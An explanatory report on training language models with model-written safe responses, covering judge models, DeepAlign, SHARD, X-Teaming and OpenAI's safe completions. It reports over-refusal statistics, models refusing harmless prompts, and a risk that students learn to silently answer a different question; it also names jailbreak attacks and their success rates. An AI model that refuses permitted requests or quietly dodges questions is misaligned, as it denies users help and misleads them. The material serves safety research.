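# Model-Written Safe Responses as Training Data, and the Risks of Letting a Model Judge Its Own Safety

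## How models are trained to answer harmful requests

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to continue passages from a vast collection of documents. Developers then train it on example requests paired with good responses, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. The assistant will also follow harmful instructions unless some of the examples teach it not to. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read 50 responses to malicious instructions from a version of Meta's LLaMA model that had trained only on general-purpose examples, and judged 44 of the responses unsafe.

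Developers therefore add safety examples, which pair a harmful request with the response they want the model to give. People can write these responses, but since about 2023 developers have often used a strong language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to write them and a model to check them. This works only to the extent that the responses that pass the check are harmless.

### Supervised fine-tuning

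The standard way to train on such examples is supervised fine-tuning. The developer assembles pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the training target, meaning the response that the model should learn to produce for that prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of y given x. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *Safer-Instruct*, describe it in exactly those terms, as maximising P(y | x). In practice the developer minimises a loss, a number that falls as the targets become more probable:

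L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and N for the number of pairs. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, so the log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x; θ) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

In an invented example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while she is away, and the target response begins "I can't help". Assume each word is one token. Before training, the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each conditional on the words before it. Their combined probability is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, which adds −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, to the loss. After some training, the three probabilities might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, which raises the combined probability to about 0.51 and lowers the loss from these words to about 0.67. Because the probabilities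 of all possible openings sum to 1, others become less likely, including ones like "Try the back window".

The formula does not measure harm. If the target explained which window to force, training would make the model more likely to give that advice. Whether this kind of training makes a model safer depends entirely on the choice of prompts and the content of the targets.

Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the loss can cover this reasoning too with little change. *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, trains them on the reasoning and the answer together. Some of its examples begin with flawed reasoning, which serves as context but is left out of the loss so that the model does not learn to reproduce it.

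### Author, judge and student

Three roles recur in this kind of training. The author model writes the training targets. The judge model labels a query or a response as harmful or harmless. The student model trains on the responses that the judge accepts.

Names for the roles vary. *ThinkSafe* (2026) calls them teacher, safety guard and student, and treats the guard as a function φ that returns 1 when it classifies a response to a prompt as safe. According to *ThinkSafe*, developers usually sample responses from a larger teacher, filter them with φ, and train the student on those that pass. Some developers discard a response that fails, while others have the author write new ones until the judge accepts one.

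A single model can fill more than one of these roles. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 write the responses and then judge whether they were safe. *ThinkSafe* replaces the larger teacher with a frozen copy of the student, which writes the targets with an added instruction saying that the prompt is harmful. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes the responses, and the student is Llama-3-8B, the same model before instruction tuning. The researchers instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to analyse how and why each request was harmful, which produced more varied text than a stock refusal. They removed empty and malformed responses and audited samples from each category of harm to check that they were safe.

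Other teams deliberately use different models to generate and judge data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a large multilingual collection of safety prompts with Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT as the generator and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They separated the two roles because model judges can fail systematically.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

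Researchers mostly score the trained student model on two numbers. The first is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response. Many of the test requests are jailbreaks, which disguise the harmful purpose as role-play, fiction or a hypothetical question. Neuwinger and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B-IT 200 harmful English prompts and got 13 harmful responses, an attack success rate of 6.5%. A judge model usually labels the responses here too, so the accuracy of the rate depends on the accuracy of the judge.

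A model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. So a second number, over-refusal, measures the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Neuwinger and colleagues measured it by replacing the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones, which produces harmless questions of the same form.

A model that rarely gives harmful responses may still refuse many harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful responses to at most 0.5% of the undisguised harmful prompts in any test set, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts in one collection and 45.1% in the other. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was just as hard to misuse but refused only 3.5% and 17.0%. The same level of safety can therefore come with a much smaller loss of helpfulness in some models than in others.

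The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high, because some of the refused requests labeled "benign" may have been reasonable to refuse. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check the labels, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They often disagreed with a "benign" label because the softened or fictional version of a request still seemed harmful.

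### Why models write the targets

The most obvious reason to use models instead of human annotators is cost. Shi and colleagues cite a figure of at least $60,000, or roughly $1.50 an item, for crowd workers alone to annotate about 40,000 items. The items came from a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful responses that the AI company Anthropic collected. Shi and colleagues' own pipeline produced 10,254 examples without annotators.

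Speed matters as much, particularly outside English. Neuwinger and colleagues call recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work "costly and slow". Their automated pipeline turned 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million validated prompts in 44 languages, more than any plausible team of annotators could produce.

Model-written responses can be more consistent than human-written ones, because a developer can give the author model one written instruction for every prompt, whereas annotators have different ideas of a good response and make their own labelling errors. But model-written responses can also be too uniform. Shi and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's responses were the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A student model trained on thousands of copies of that line learns to decline, but not how to explain the problem or offer a safer alternative.

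Having a model write and check responses also helps protect the welfare of the people who would otherwise do this work, because they read less material about suicide, sexual content, hate speech and violence. Any careful project still needs people to read some of the responses to audit the results.

The human-made data available in 2023 was also poorly suited to this purpose. Bianchi and colleagues looked at two public datasets from Anthropic and found that many of the responses to malicious questions were evasive or lacked a proper refusal. In one example, a user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it can't say because it isn't familiar with stealing from such stores. Anthropic had warned developers not to train dialogue agents on the data.

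A safety-trained model is also unusually well suited to writing safe responses. It will often refuse to invent or translate harmful prompts, which Neuwinger and colleagues list as one of the main obstacles to making safety data automatically. But when the developer wants a safe response to a harmful prompt, a refusal is often acceptable.

### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

Bianchi and colleagues gave an early and clear demonstration of what model-written targets can do. They drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's collection and had GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, write safe responses, most of which were refusals. The researchers reviewed the responses by hand, a job that a judge model does in later work. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo turn the questions into instructions, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.

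They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 general-purpose ones and trained three small models (two versions of LLaMA and one of Falcon). Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples and had fallen substantially with 500 to 1,000. The paper's main claim is that a large improvement is possible when safety examples make up about 3% of the data. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16 without safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000 of them.

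The researchers scored safety using a model they had trained on human ratings of harm and OpenAI's moderation service. They acknowledged that an OpenAI grader is a biased choice for judging a model trained on OpenAI outputs. Both graders and the researchers' own blind comparison of responses showed an improvement, so it is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

The form of the prompts also mattered, because refusal learned on one phrasing carried over only partly to another. Students trained on the original questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than students trained on instructions, even though the subject matter was the same.

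The researchers also found what they called exaggerated safety, now more often called over-refusal. They tested the students on 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as where to shoot a photo. The student trained with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of them as unsafe. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the student had learned to react to alarming words because the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

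In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own harmless responses to jailbreak prompts. The model produced 64 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that had drawn both harmful and harmless responses, and used one harmless response to each as its training target. They trained one version of the model on the half of these prompts that had most often drawn harmful responses. They trained another version on the same half, alternating with harmless prompts that were written to look like jailbreaks and paired with responses that did not refuse.

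| Training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate | Refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreak prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreak prompts and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

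The second row, a control, shows that further training alone caused little of the increase in refusals. The jailbreak examples caused most of it. Adding the lookalikes undid more than half of the increase, which supports Bianchi and colleagues' guess, but it also raised the attack success rate by three percentage points. The model trained on the mixture still refused about half of the harmless lookalikes, more than twice as many as the model refused before this training.

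### Relying on a proprietary author

Developers who use a company's model through its paid service do not control how long it stays available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for both gpt-3.5-turbo, the author model in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, and gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 that Shi and colleagues used as both author and judge. Once a model is shut down, outsiders can still inspect the published data, but they can't use the model to generate more or to judge a disputed item again.

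OpenAI will withdraw newer models too: GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but gave only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Developers can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights, like the Llama and Gemma models above, because they can keep a copy.

The provider's contract may also limit what a developer can do with the text. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers bars them from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, except to fine-tune OpenAI's own models or to build classifiers they don't distribute. A developer could therefore train a private judge model on OpenAI outputs, but training a general-purpose student model might break the agreement, which does not define what counts as competing. Anthropic's *Commercial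 Terms* also forbid customers to use its services to train competing models.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. It found large differences between companies, vague wording, and irregular updates. Anyone who plans to release a student model trained on another company's outputs needs to check the terms in force at the time.

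## Rewriting the query, rewriting the response, or writing a new one

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and *Safer-Instruct*, a model read a harmful request and wrote a safe response from scratch. Other developers have a model rewrite harmful text. A "harmless rewrite" may be a rewritten query or a rewritten response, and the phrase could loosely cover a new response that replaces a harmful one. Each practice lets different mistakes into the training data.

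Suppose a user asks a model without safety training, "How can I read my sister's text messages without her finding out?" The model replies, "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked, and mark the messages as unread when you finish. If you're worried about her, you could also ask her what's going on." The table shows what each practice might produce from this invented exchange.

| Practice | What the author model does | Training target |
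|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the query | Changes the question to "How can I read my sister's text messages with her permission?" and answers that | "Ask her to link your phone to her messaging account. She can do it in her settings." |
| Rewriting the response | Edits the harmful reply | "It's best to leave her phone alone. If you're worried about her, ask her what's going on." |
| Writing a new response | Sets the harmful reply aside and responds to the original question | "I can't help you read her messages in secret, because they're private. Has something happened that worries you?" |

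In every row the student trains on the original question, about reading the messages in secret. Only the target differs.

### Rewriting the query

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, built a training method called DeepAlign on rewritten queries. They took pairs of harmful queries and harmful responses, (q, a), from the training data of an earlier defence called circuit breakers. They turned each pair into a training example in four steps:

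1. A safety-trained model received q, with an instruction to remove the harmful intent but keep the sentence structure and wording as much as possible. Its output was a harmless query, q′.
2. The model that the researchers were about to train answered q′. Its answer was a′.
3. WildGuard, an openly available judge model, checked q′ and a′. If it flagged either of them, the researchers discarded the example.
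4. The researchers treated a′ as the safe response to the original query, q.

GPT-4 wrote none of this data. The researchers also made no second attempt at the queries they discarded.

The wording of q′ needs to stay close to q because the model writes a′ without reading q, so a′ is relevant to q only to the extent that the two queries are alike. Similar wording also makes a′ easier to learn. If q asks about a sister's messages, the student already gives a fairly high probability to an answer on that topic. Training would have to change the student more to produce an answer about gardening, which would start with a much lower probability.

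Zhang and colleagues have the student write a′ for a similar reason. A model tends to give high probability to its own phrasing, while another model's answers could introduce inconsistencies that make training harder. The same q′ can be used for many students, since no student has to learn to write it. The researchers did not compare a′ from the student with a′ from another source, though the SHARD project, described below, ran a similar comparison.

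DeepAlign does more than train the student to predict a′ after q. It acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as the text passes through its layers. For each example, the researchers spliced together the harmful query, the first few tokens of the harmful answer, and then a′ from its second token onward. The splice imitates a model that has begun to comply and then changes course. They computed three sets of hidden states:

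- H_student, from the student reading the spliced text
- H_bad, from a frozen copy of the original model reading the same spliced text
- H_safe, from the frozen copy reading the harmless exchange of q′ and a′

The main loss is

L = −α · cos(H_student, H_safe − H_bad) − β · cos(H_student, H_safe − H_bad)

where the α term covers the last few tokens of the harmful part and the β term covers the tokens of a′. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Lowering the loss therefore moves the student's hidden states in the direction that leads from the harmful exchange to the harmless one. The α term leaves the earlier harmful tokens alone, because the student needs the information that something harmful came before. A second loss keeps the student's hidden states on the harmless exchange close to the original model's.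 When the researchers removed that second loss, the student produced only nonsense.

They tested the method on 520 harmful requests, first undisguised and then with six kinds of jailbreak. They measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | No added defence | Circuit breakers | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
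| Attack success, undisguised requests | 1.15% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Attack success, CodeAttack | 89.81% | 45.19% | 0% |
| Attack success, DRA | 93.65% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, CipherChat | 16.54% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, GCG | 30.19% | 1.73% | 0.77% |
| Attack success, FLRT | 94.61% | 80.96% | 5.96% |
| Attack success, SCAV | 66.92% | 59.23% | 7.88% |
| Refusal of OR-Bench prompts | 11.89% | 53.69% | 10.09% |
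| Refusal of the hardest OR-Bench prompts | 84.53% | 99.17% | 81.50% |

Circuit breakers made the model refuse more than four times as many ordinary OR-Bench prompts. DeepAlign made it slightly less likely to refuse them and protected much better against three of the six attacks. General helpfulness fell only slightly, although about 0.5% of responses contained nonsensical tokens.

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much of this comes from using a′ instead of a refusal. In one, they dropped the hidden-state method and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the ordinary way, with q as the prompt. They trained one version on the model's own responses to q, which were mostly refusals, and the other on a′. CodeAttack succeeded 87.69% of the time against the version trained on refusals and 63.84% against the version trained on a′. SCAV succeeded 15.38% and 7.69% of the time, respectively.

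Relevant answers did better, but the comparison is a little unfair to refusals. The model had already given those refusals to those queries, so training on them could change very little. Refusals written by a different author, with proper explanations, would have been a stronger baseline. With a′ alone, CodeAttack succeeds 64% of the time, so the model is not well defended. Most of the protection against that attack seems to come from the hidden-state training.

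The other experiment kept the hidden-state training but computed H_safe from the harmful query followed by a refusal. CodeAttack still never succeeded, but SCAV's success rate rose from 7.88% to 63.07%, and FLRT's rose from 2% to 76% on a sample of 100 requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusals being too similar. They argue that if a model has only one way of being safe, an attacker can disable it by shifting the hidden states in a single direction, whereas varied answers are harder to disable. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the query as well as the response, so some of the difference may come from having a harmless query in the reference text.

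*Bleeding Pathways*, a revised version presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, covers nine attacks instead of six. Its abstract still describes contextually appropriate safe responses to harmful queries, and does not mention a new author model or a rule for regenerating rejected answers.

The sister example shows a gap in DeepAlign's safety check. WildGuard judges a′ alongside the harmless q′, but the student learns it as a response to the harmful q. Advice on linking a phone to a sister's messaging account is fine for someone who has her permission, but it also points someone who wants to read her messages in secret to the setting they need. The instruction to preserve the wording may make such cases more common, because the smallest edit that makes a request harmless is often to add permission or a good motive, which leaves the requested information unchanged. DeepAlign's low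 attack success rates suggest that such cases were rare in its data, but a developer could easily close the gap by having the judge check a′ against q as well.

### Rewriting the response

Rewriting the response goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022. A model with no safety training first answers a harmful request, often harmfully. The developer then has the same model criticise its answer in light of a written principle and revise the answer to fix the problems. This can happen several times, with different principles from a list called the constitution. The final revision becomes the training target for the original request. (A later stage of the method uses reinforcement learning on a model's preferences between pairs of responses.)

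Revising an answer can preserve its useful parts, like the suggestion to talk to the sister, but it can also preserve harmful ones. A careless revision of the invented reply might remove the advice to wait for an unlocked phone but keep the tip about marking messages as unread.

Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, rewrite responses for nearly the opposite reason. Their drafts come from safety-trained models, so the usual fault is too much caution. The model first answers a sensitive query as usual. It then rewrites the query to bring out a legitimate need the user might have, and uses the new version to guide a rewrite of its answer. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the original queries paired with the rewritten answers. SHARD thus rewrites the query as well, but its training target is not a direct answer to the new query.

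The rewriting follows eleven general principles, which the researchers drew up under the supervision of a philosophy professor. One comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that only harm to others justifies restricting a person's freedom. Another, from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, is to use the least restrictive measure that prevents the harm. GPT-5.4 adapted the principles to five categories of harm, including privacy and explicit content.

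The researchers applied SHARD to seven models from four families. They took prompts from Do-Not-Answer, which has 939 prompts that a responsible model should not comply with, and from the English part of LinguaSafe, which has 3,267 prompts that range from harmless to highly harmful. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, compared the responses in pairs and picked the more helpful one or declared a tie.

Even before any training, the judge usually preferred the rewritten answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, it preferred the rewritten answer for 70.1% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 73.3% of LinguaSafe prompts, and the original for only 3.7% of each. Mistral-7B was an exception. Its rewritten answers lost more often than they won (55.2% to 22.9% on Do-Not-Answer), apparently because the model made little use of the rewritten prompt.

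Llama-3.1-8B improved the most after training on its own answers. Its new responses to test prompts beat its old ones 89.7% of the time and lost 9.1%. Manoranjan and colleagues also trained each model on answers that a larger teacher, Qwen3.5-122B, had rewritten. With the teacher's answers, Llama-3.1-8B won 83.4% of the time and lost 16.3%. Phi-4 and both Qwen models also did at least as well with their own answers as with the teacher's.

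This gives some support to DeepAlign's decision to have the student write a′. A model's own style may be easier for it to reproduce, even when a larger model could write a better answer. But Mistral-7B benefited from the teacher's answers and not from its own. The comparison measured helpfulness, so it does not show whether the student's or the teacher's targets contained less harm.

The filter that selected the training data did not test for safety. The researchers kept a rewritten answer if Gemma-4-31B judged it more helpful than the original, and discarded it otherwise. An answer that reveals a harmful detail can pass, and may seem more helpful because of that detail. When a prompt has no innocent reading, such as a request for a particular nurse's home address, the model refuses both times, the judge rates the two refusals as equally helpful, and the filter discards the example. The filter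 therefore tends to remove prompts for which refusal is the right answer.

The selection pressure is probably strongest on the most harmful prompts, where the risk is also greatest. On the most harmful LinguaSafe prompts, the rewritten answers won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4%, on average across the seven models. On the harmless ones, wins and losses were almost equal. Models already answer harmless prompts adequately, but they tend to refuse very harmful ones, and nearly any substantive answer looks helpful compared with a refusal.

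Manoranjan and colleagues checked safety after the fact. In pairwise comparisons of harmfulness, the judge declared a tie between the rewritten and original answers at least 90% of the time for every model, and usually more than 95%. This shows only that the rewritten answers were about as safe as the originals. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3, labelled between 91.5% and 100% of the SHARD responses safe. These results make a large safety failure unlikely, but a safety filter might still have caught as many as one response in twelve. Gemma-4-31B both filtered the data and scored the main results, though two judges with no role in the filtering reached similar conclusions.

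The researchers also tested which of the two rewriting steps mattered more. With both steps, Qwen3.5-27B's answers to the Do-Not-Answer prompts won 68.9% of comparisons with the originals and lost 4.5%. Without query rewriting they did no worse, winning 70.3% and losing 1.7%. Without response rewriting they won only 20.9% and lost 76.0%. Query rewriting helped more on LinguaSafe, but response rewriting still accounted for most of the improvement. Rewriting only the query therefore looks like a poor choice, at least if the aim is to give users a more helpful answer.

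### Writing a new response

A developer can also discard the harmful response and have the author model write another. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for multi-turn conversations. They used language models to steer GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gradually towards 10,000 harmful goals. When a conversation ended in a harmful answer, they replaced the answer with a refusal. The resulting dataset, XGuard-Train, has 30,695 conversations averaging about five turns.

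The author model receives the harmful goal, the conversation so far, the user's last message and the unsafe answer. It is instructed to explain why the request is unsafe, withhold the harmful information, and make the reply fit naturally into the conversation. Although the model receives the unsafe answer, its reply is a new response because the instructions don't require it to keep any part of that answer.

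Reading the old answer is useful in a long conversation, because the last message may look harmless by itself. A user who has spent three turns talking about his sister's phone might finish with "And what would I do after that?" A writer who saw only that line could not tell what to refuse. The drawback is that a detailed explanation of why the old answer is dangerous might repeat some of its dangerous content.

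In their account of the dataset, Rahman and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the refusals, and they describe no check on its output. A newly written refusal is probably the safest kind of target to leave unchecked. The earlier turns are a bigger concern, since the instructions cover only the reply to the last message. In one of the example attacks, the attacked model's second reply already scored 4 out of 5 for harmfulness, the score for explicitly prohibited content. If a training conversation contains such a reply and the loss covers every turn, the student will learn to produce it. The developer can prevent this by leaving the earlier turns out of the loss, as *STAR-S* does with flawed reasoning.

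Training on XGuard-Train made models harder to attack, although the size of the effect is unclear. Rahman and colleagues' attack succeeded 80.5% of the time against a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only on general-purpose data. For the version also trained on XGuard-Train, they report a success rate of 22.6% in the text and 52.2% in a table. According to a note in the table, the higher figure comes from a more intensive form of the attack.

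Harmless rewrites can also be used to train a detector instead of serving as training targets. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, had GPT-4 rewrite unsafe prompts for this purpose. Their system, SafeSwitch, reads a model's hidden states and estimates whether the model is about to give a harmful response. If so, it changes the last stage of the model's computation to favour a refusal.

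A detector needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. If the harmful prompts all had a distinctive style, the detector might learn the style instead of the harm. GPT-4 therefore replaced the harmful words in each prompt but kept the sentence structure. It was allowed to change the topic. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a friend's party. This pair is good for training a detector because the two sentences have the same form but only one is harmful.

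In SafeSwitch, GPT-4 also wrote refusals of unsafe requests, with explanations. Those refusals are training targets and belong in the same category as the newly written responses in *X-Teaming*. The rewritten prompts are used only as examples for the detector, so it does no harm if they go off topic.

### When the answer changes the subject

It would do damage in DeepAlign, because if a developer used the question about desserts as q′, the student would learn to respond to a question about poisoning a dog by listing desserts. WildGuard would be unlikely to flag this, since the dessert question and its answer are both harmless.

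Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by asking for similar wording, but changing one or two words can produce a different question. "How can I read my sister's handwriting?" is worded much like the original query about her messages, but a good answer to it would discuss the shapes of letters. The user couldn't tell from a′ that the assistant had declined the original request, because a′ is an honest answer to another question. From thousands of such examples, a student could learn to change the subject without saying so. The spliced training texts add to this worry because they go straight from the opening of a harmful answer into a harmless one.

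This hardly matters for someone with bad intentions, but it matters more for a user with a good reason to ask, such as a parent who has found signs that a stranger is messaging a young child. After an open refusal, that parent knows to rephrase the question or look for help elsewhere. If the assistant instead gives a fluent answer to a slightly different question, the parent may think that it misunderstood or that no better advice exists. A safe completion, which gives whatever help the safety policy allows, would at least address the parent's problem.

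The published results only partly settle whether DeepAlign has this effect. On OR-Bench, the grader counted unrelated answers as refusals, and the refusal rate still fell slightly after training, so the student did not start dodging harmless questions. But on harmful requests, the attack success rate measures only harm, so a response that changes the subject without saying so gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often their model's responses to harmful requests acknowledged the question.

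SHARD's filter is better suited to catching this problem because Gemma-4-31B compares both answers with the user's original prompt, so an answer to a different question should usually lose. The poor results without response rewriting are consistent with this, but they do not prove that irrelevance was the cause. The filter can penalise a vague change of subject even when the model announces it. When asked how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, Mistral-24B declined and offered general help with cybersecurity. That answer lost to the original, which also declined but listed specific courses and practice platforms.

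DeepAlign's filter checks for harm but not relevance, while SHARD's rewards relevance without checking for harm. A developer could apply both tests to each target and show the judge the original query each time.

A more direct remedy is to begin a′ with an acknowledgement, such as "I can't help you read her messages in secret, but if she agrees, you could set up a shared account." However, thousands of targets would then open with much the same refusal, and Zhang and colleagues blame that uniformity for making models easy to attack. Varying the wording and position of the acknowledgement might avoid this, but their experiments compared only plain refusals with answers that contained no acknowledgement.

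## What counts as a harmless response

A filter that checks training targets for harm needs a definition of harm, and developers' definitions differ. A response may count as harmless because it refuses, breaks no rule of a written policy, gives no material help to someone who wants to do harm, or is safer than another response to the same prompt. Two judge models that use different definitions could therefore label the same response differently, even if both apply their definitions perfectly.

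Refusal is the easiest of these to check, since most refusals contain a phrase like "I can't help". But a judge that accepts only refusals rejects every useful answer, and a student trained on the accepted responses will tend to over-refuse. Even a refusal can do harm if its explanation reveals harmful information.

A written policy lets the developer change what counts as harmless. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, give the example of a health company that wants its assistant to explain general wellness but never to diagnose. A judge trained to flag all medical advice would wrongly reject the wellness explanations. In their system, one model argues from the text of the policy that a response is harmful, another defends the response, and a third decides. When the researchers replaced the safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, the system classified 100 Wikipedia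 edits with 90% accuracy without further training.

CourtGuard also shows that the practical threat a response poses can differ from how badly it breaks a policy. The model that gives the verdict scores each response from 1 to 3 for breaking the policy and from 1 to 3 for the practical threat. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or more means unsafe. A response that plainly breaks a rule but would help nobody do harm scores 4 (3 + 1), and so does one that no rule covers but that a criminal could use (1 + 3). A developer who needs a yes or a no for these borderline responses has to decide whether the policy violation or the practical threat matters more.

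### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to refuse requests that looked harmful and to comply with the rest. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts to o3, a model trained that way. Both prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, so a full answer to either would carry the same risk. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem but refused the blunter one.

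The paper, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes the method the company used for GPT-5 instead. Under this method, safety is judged mainly by the response. OpenAI's old policy on illegal activity depended on whether the prompt asked for something too close to "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new threshold, a response is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", which means it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for a crime can all count. The model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not targeted or highly actionable help.

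The user's intent matters only when he states it outright. If he says he wants to blow up a building, for example, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. A judge applying this policy therefore has to read the prompt as well as the response.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A model receives each prompt together with the relevant policy and chooses one of three response modes:

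- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but does not rule it out
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains the refusal and suggests alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part

A judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe responses. The student then trains on the rest, without the policy in the prompt.

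The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student writes responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Full compliance with the policy gives s = 1, a severe or definite violation gives s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives.

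Suppose a user asks, "How do people get into someone else's text messages?" She may be worried about her own phone, or she may want to spy on somebody. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| An overview of common methods, with advice on checking her own phone | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same overview, plus one detail that a spy could use | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
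| Full instructions for secretly copying the messages | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores means that helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation. If the developer added them instead, the full instructions and the bare refusal would score nearly the same, at 1 and 1.1.

However, the formula does not rule out minor violations. The overview with the extra detail scores far higher than the bare refusal, and it would also score higher than a well-explained refusal with a helpfulness of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while keeping strictly to the policy, but the reward trades helpfulness against compliance whenever s is above zero.

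### How safe completions compare with refusals

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data the same.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each version responded to every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. It also classified the apparent intent of each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, which here means unclear.

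The version with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is smaller than it sounds, because a bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a response that adds some safety education scores 2.

The version with safe completions was slightly less safe than the version trained to refuse in one area, malicious prompts about illegal activity. The reward may have contributed to this, since it can favour a helpful response with a minor violation over a refusal. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably not very harmful. They had a model grade severity separately, without seeing the policy. It rated a smaller share of the unsafe responses as moderate or high severity for the version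 with safe completions than for the version trained to refuse, whatever the user's intent.

The automatic safety grader applied the same OpenAI policy that the training was based on, so agreement between the two is not surprising. The human evaluation is a better test because the reviewers never saw the policy. They judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, and rated safety by the risk of enabling harm. They rated 90% of responses from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30%. The share of responses with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion version.

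Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is more capable and had different training data, so these differences can't be attributed to safe completions alone. In the controlled comparison on the same biology prompts, the two versions were equally safe, and safe completions raised helpfulness by about half a point.

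### When "chosen" only means safer

Many safety datasets contain pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers often use both to train a model to prefer the chosen response. The chosen response is often just the less harmful of the two, so a developer who needs harmless training targets can't rely on the "chosen" label to find them.

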